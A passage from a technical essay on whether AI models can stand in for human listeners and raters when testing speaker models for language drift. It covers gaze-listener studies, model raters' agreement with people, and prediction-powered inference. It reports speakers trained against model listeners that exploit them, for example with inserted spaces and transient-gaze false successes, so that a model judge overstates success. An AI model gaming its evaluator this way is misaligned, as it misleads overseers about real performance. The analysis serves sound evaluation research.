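A model standing in for a human listener has to misunderstand messages the way people do. If the target is the red box and the message is "the box with the blue label", people will open the blue box. A model might guess that the speaker swapped the colours and open the red box, and the researcher will then wrongly conclude that the message was clear. If the message is "the box near the door" and both boxes are near it, the model should give each box a probability of about one half. A single answer can't show this, so it is better to record the model's probabilities or ask it many times with random sampling.

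A high success rate on ordinary messages is weak evidence that a model fails on the same messages as people. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) replaced the human listener in recorded games with open-weight models. In the first game, a person described one of three colour patches. The best model, the largest version of Qwen2-VL, found the right patch 87.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for human listeners. These figures don't show whether the model and the people failed on the same descriptions. If their failures never overlapped, their results would differ on 22.5% of the descriptions. If the model failed on every description that people failed on, and a few more, their results would differ on only 2.5%. The correlation between the two sets of results could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.88.

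In the second game, the candidates were three grids of nine patches each. The same model's success rate fell to 66.5%, while people reached 92.7%. The models tended to choose whichever position the description mentioned. One speaker described the grid on the left as "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue", and all eight models whose answers the paper prints chose the grid on the right. The human listener took "right" to mean a corner of the grid and chose correctly. People had an advantage because they could ask the speaker questions, while the models only read the finished exchange. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

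To check whether a model can stand in for people in a drift test, a researcher can give both the same few hundred messages. These should include messages from before and after reward training, as well as some that are deliberately false or ambiguous. The researcher should then compare the model's results with people's separately for each type of message, because a close match on the easy messages can hide a poor match on the rest.

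### A model listener that misjudged the effect of training

The clicking study, *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, shows how much a model listener and people can differ about the same speakers. The researchers trained eight versions of one speaker, a model called Molmo, with two kinds of model listener. The ordinary listener pointed at the object it matched to the message. The gaze listener, trained on 16,982 recordings of people listening to descriptions, predicted where a person's eyes would move after each word.

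The researchers then tested all the speakers with people and with a third model, Qwen2.5-VL, which had not been used in the training. The human test used 200 examples from each of four sets of photographs, with three listeners per message. The paper reports 586 participants in its ethics statement and 633 in its appendix.

| Listener used in training | What earned the speaker a reward | Success with Qwen2.5-VL | Success with people | Words | Seconds to target |
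|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Molmo) | – | 45.7% | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary | a correct final guess | 61.9% | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary | a correct guess at any point | 58.0% | 85.0% | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Ordinary | words that brought the guess closer | 52.1% | 73.9% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary | words up to the first correct guess | 46.2% | 66.8% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gaze | gaze ending on the target | 54.3% | 77.7% | 11.0 | 8.3 |
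| Gaze | gaze on the target at any point | 51.8% | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze | words that brought the gaze closer | 51.4% | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Gaze | words up to the first gaze on the target | 54.2% | 73.3% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| People wrote the descriptions | – | 89.0% | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Qwen2.5-VL and human listeners agreed on the two most successful speakers. But all eight trained speakers beat the original with Qwen2.5-VL as the listener, while three of them did worse than the original with people. The clearest case is the speaker that ended up sending about two words, whose success rose by half a point with the model and fell by more than eight points with people. The other two declines, of one or two points, could be chance.

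The two-word messages failed mainly where they were ambiguous. In photographs with several similar objects, people's success fell from 62.8% with the original speaker to 52.0%, but the model listener's rose from 33.2% to 35.6%. When the target was the only object of its kind, people succeeded 88.3% of the time with both speakers. "Man", one of the printed examples, is enough if the photograph shows only one man. A developer relying on Qwen2.5-VL would not have seen that the shorter messages left out information people needed.

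The stand-in came within four points of people on human descriptions but was 30 points behind on the original Molmo's messages, so testing it only on human descriptions would not have exposed the problem. Scoring was stricter for the model, which had to draw a box closely matching the target's, while people only had to click inside the target's box. But the same rule applied to the human descriptions, so strict scoring alone doesn't explain why the gap grew so much.

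The researchers also combined success and length in one measure,

d = √(A² + W²),

where A is the share of the original speaker's shortfall in success, compared with human descriptions, that remains after training, and W is the share of its excess length that remains. The original speaker scores √2, or 1.41, and a speaker as successful and brief as people scores 0. With the model as the listener, the best speaker was the gaze-trained one rewarded for words up to the first gaze on the target, at 0.81. With people it came fifth, at 1.11. People's results favoured the speaker rewarded for gaze on the target at any point, at 0.88, which had come fourth with the model.

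The researchers suspect that the model's favourite had learned from false successes. Its reward counted a success as soon as the predicted gaze reached the target, even if the gaze then moved away. In games with held-out pictures, the predicted gaze stayed on the target only 37% of the time after reaching it.

The speaker rewarded for bringing the ordinary listener's guess closer did well with the model listener but was less intelligible to people. It put extra spaces in 53% of its messages, sometimes in the middle of a word, and the synthetic voice then pronounced the pieces badly. People requested the text of 9% of its messages, compared with 3% to 5% for the other speakers. The researchers think the spaces gave the listener extra chances to guess without adding any meaning. Some of the lost intelligibility may therefore come from the voice, and people reading the messages might have understood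 them better.

### Why related models can be blind to drift

The worst stand-in is the listener used in training, because the speaker has learned to send whatever that listener responds to. Wang and colleagues found that their speakers' success fell to near chance with a held-out listener, which had played no part in training them. The drop depended on the speakers being free to use strange words. When the researchers limited them to the 15 words needed for describing shapes, success on new games was 90% with the training listener and 80% with held-out ones.

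The researchers reduced the problem by training speakers with several listeners, each of which had learned from different examples. Such listeners agree about ordinary descriptions but often disagree about nonsense. If one listener gives the target a probability of 0.99 after a meaningless string, and two others give it 0.02 and 0.01, the average is 0.34. That is about the same as a blind guess among three pictures, so the string earns little reward. Speakers trained with 30 listeners did about as well with held-out listeners as with the ones used in training. The share of their output that came from the vocabulary of shapes rose from 1% to 48%, but more than half still came from elsewhere. No people took part either, so success with several model listeners doesn't prove that a person would understand.

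Two models can also share associations even if they never trained together. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o describe one of ten invented flags. In the natural condition, it used up to five words of ordinary language. In the efficient condition, it first invented a compact vocabulary for the pictures, then sent a single word. The receivers, four models and 15 people, never saw that vocabulary. Outsiders can sometimes work out what such a word means. For example, in a similar game with real flags, GPT-4o invented "Lionblade" for a lion holding a sword.

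| Receiver | Natural language | Efficient language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Average of four models | 80% | 47% |
| People | 85% | 43% |

The models' average looks like a good stand-in for people largely by luck. In the efficient condition, the four models' scores ranged from 24% to 71%. Without the weakest model, Pixtral, the average would have been 55%.

GPT-4o's lead over people grew from 12 points with natural language to 28 with the invented words. Carmeli and colleagues suggest that it may be better at the task or better at decoding messages from a similar model. The 12-point lead on ordinary descriptions gives a rough idea of how much is skill, and the increase would be expected if the two copies shared associations that people lack. The study tested only 15 people, so the size of the increase is uncertain. It also involved no reward training, so the words were newly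 invented rather than ordinary words whose meanings had drifted.

Shared associations could hide drift in ordinary words too. Suppose the pictures used to train a family of models often showed red boxes beside doors. A speaker from that family might come to rely on "the box near the door" to mean the red box, and a listener from the same family would tend to open it, while people would still have to guess. A researcher who used this listener as a stand-in for people would see a high success rate and no sign of ambiguity. More capable models don't necessarily avoid this. In the study by Jones and colleagues, two copies of GPT-5 did far better than GPT-5 paired with a person.

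A stand-in should therefore come from a different model family than the speaker and take no part in the speaker's training. Staying out of the training is not enough. Qwen2.5-VL did so in the clicking study and still misjudged several speakers. But the fixed listener in the 2020 cartoon game predicted people's results fairly well for most speakers, so a stand-in can work.

### Models as raters

Model raters have a similar weakness with machine-written text. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, which contains 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged. Eleven models judged the same items, usually with the same instructions as the people. GPT-4o's average kappa with people was 0.28 for judgements in categories, and its average correlation with them was 0.50 for judgements on a scale.

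The averages hide large differences between tasks. On one dataset about the factual accuracy of summaries, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.72, almost the same as the 0.74 between one person and the combined human verdict. On one set of conversations it was 0.05, compared with 0.58 for people. Every model also agreed with people less on machine-written text, which makes up almost all of a drift test, than on human-written text. The two kinds of text came with different tasks, which may explain some of this gap, but Bavaresco and colleagues suspect that models are biased towards machine-written text.

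Another comparison in the collection is closer to the problem of fluent messages with the wrong meaning. Models had to choose which of two answers followed an instruction. GPT-4o's kappa with people was 0.84 on natural examples but 0.58 on adversarial ones, where the worse answer is designed to look attractive. Gemini 1.5's fell from 0.79 to 0.29. Validating either model on the natural examples alone would have greatly overstated its agreement with people on the adversarial ones.

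Agreement with human raters can also be the wrong goal. Bavaresco and colleagues note that people and models may agree because they share a bias. If human raters overlook the blue box and approve "the box near the door", a model that makes the same mistake will match them perfectly. Comparing a model's ratings with what human listeners did is safer.

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) tested judgements about implied meaning more directly. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. When an answer seems to break one of these expectations, they look for an unstated meaning. If someone asks how Alex's performance went and hears only "Alex sang a song", they may infer that the performance was dull.

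The researchers showed 91 people short exchanges of this kind and asked whether the answer violated a particular expectation. People most often said it did not. GPT-3.5-turbo found violations in almost every exchange, answering "no violation" less than 10% of the time even for plain, helpful answers. A rater like this would catch every drifted message only because it flags nearly all messages. People and the model were asked differently worded questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to how current models would do.

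The same model did better at suggesting what a speaker might have meant. People judged its suggestions about as natural as interpretations the researchers had written. To detect drift, it may therefore work better to ask a model what a message means and compare the answer with the target than to ask whether anything is wrong with the message. People would still have to confirm that they understand the message the same way.

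### Correcting a model's scores with a small human sample

An imperfect stand-in can still save money if people check some of its results. Suppose a model listener acts on 10,000 messages from one speaker and succeeds with 78% of them. A researcher then picks 400 of these messages at random and gives each to one person. The results below are invented.

| | Model succeeded | Model failed |
|---|---|---|
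| Person succeeded | 288 | 12 |
| Person failed | 32 | 68 |

On these 400 messages, people succeeded 75% of the time and the model 80%, so the model's success rate overestimated people's by five points. Subtracting five points from the model's 78% on the full set gives an estimate of 73% for people.

This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining a small set of real measurements with many predictions. For an average, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the formula

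estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃<sub>i</sub>) + (1/n) Σ (Y<sub>i</sub> − f(X<sub>i</sub>)).

The first part is the model's average over the N messages in the large set. The second is the correction, the average difference between the human result Y and the model's result f on the n messages that people also received. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that the confidence intervals are valid however good or bad the model is, and that they narrow as its predictions improve.

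In the example, adding the model's results to the human results lowers the standard error from 2.2 percentage points to 1.7. Without the model, a researcher would need about 656 human judgements to be equally precise. The model helps because its result usually matches the person's, as it did on 356 messages here, so the difference between the two varies less from message to message than the human result does.

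Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had already applied a closely related method, control variates, to machine-written text. Their estimate is equivalent to

Ȳ − λ(f̄<sub>n</sub> − f̄<sub>N</sub>),

where Ȳ is the human average, f̄<sub>n</sub> is the model's average on the messages that people received, and f̄<sub>N</sub> is its average on the full set. The weight λ is the covariance between the human and model results divided by the variance of the model's results. Here it is 0.12/0.16, or 0.75. The model did two points better on the sample than on the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly too easy, so the estimate is 75 − 0.75 × 2 = 73.5%. The standard error falls a little further, to 1.6 points. A weight of 1 gives the earlier estimate of 73%, and a weight of 0 ignores the model.

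*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) explains that, with a well-chosen weight and a large set of model scores, the share of human judgements saved is the square of the correlation between the human and model results. The correlation in the example is 0.69, so the saving is about 48%. Training the model on earlier human judgements can raise the correlation, but judgements collected before a speaker drifted may contain no information about the new meanings.

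### When the saving disappears

Drift can remove the saving. Suppose people again succeed with 75% of the 400 messages, but the stand-in shares the speaker's private convention and succeeds with 98%, and its few failures are unrelated to theirs. If it also succeeds with 98% of the full set, the estimate is still correct, since 98 minus 23 is 75. But the standard error is now 2.3 points, slightly worse than the 2.2 from the human results alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss of precision by using the data to choose how much weight to give the model's results, which here is zero. If the stand-in is the joint listener, the correction is the listener gap with its sign reversed, so it is worth reporting even when it saves no money.

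Differences between people limit the saving too. Chaganty and colleagues measured it as

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ),

the number of ordinary human judgements that each judgement is worth when combined with the model's scores. Here ρ is the correlation between the model's score and the average verdict of many people. The ratio γ compares the variation between people judging the same message with the variation between messages. If γ is 1, even a perfect model makes each human judgement worth only two. With "the box near the door", for example, a model can know that half of people will open the red box, but it can't predict which box the next person will open.

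Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgements of machine-written summaries and answers, and combined them with overlap scores such as BLEU. This cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%, because the overlap scores were weakly related to the human ones and people often disagreed with each other. When people edited a summary to improve it, instead of rating its overall quality from 1 to 3, γ, which measures the noise in human judgements, fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But the amount of editing a summary needs isn't the same as its rated quality, so a researcher must check that a less noisy question still measures meaning.

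The model must also score many more messages than people have judged. If it scores only the same 400, f̄<sub>n</sub> and f̄<sub>N</sub> are identical, so the correction cancels out and only the human average remains.

Finally, the human sample has to come from the same version of the speaker as the model's scores. In the clicking study, people's success rate with the original speaker was 29.5 points higher than the model listener's. Adding that gap to the model's 54.2% for the speaker that did best with it on the combined measure would predict a human success rate of about 84%, but the actual rate was 73.3%. A developer who reused the old correction would have reported a nine-point improvement for a speaker that people understood no better than the original.
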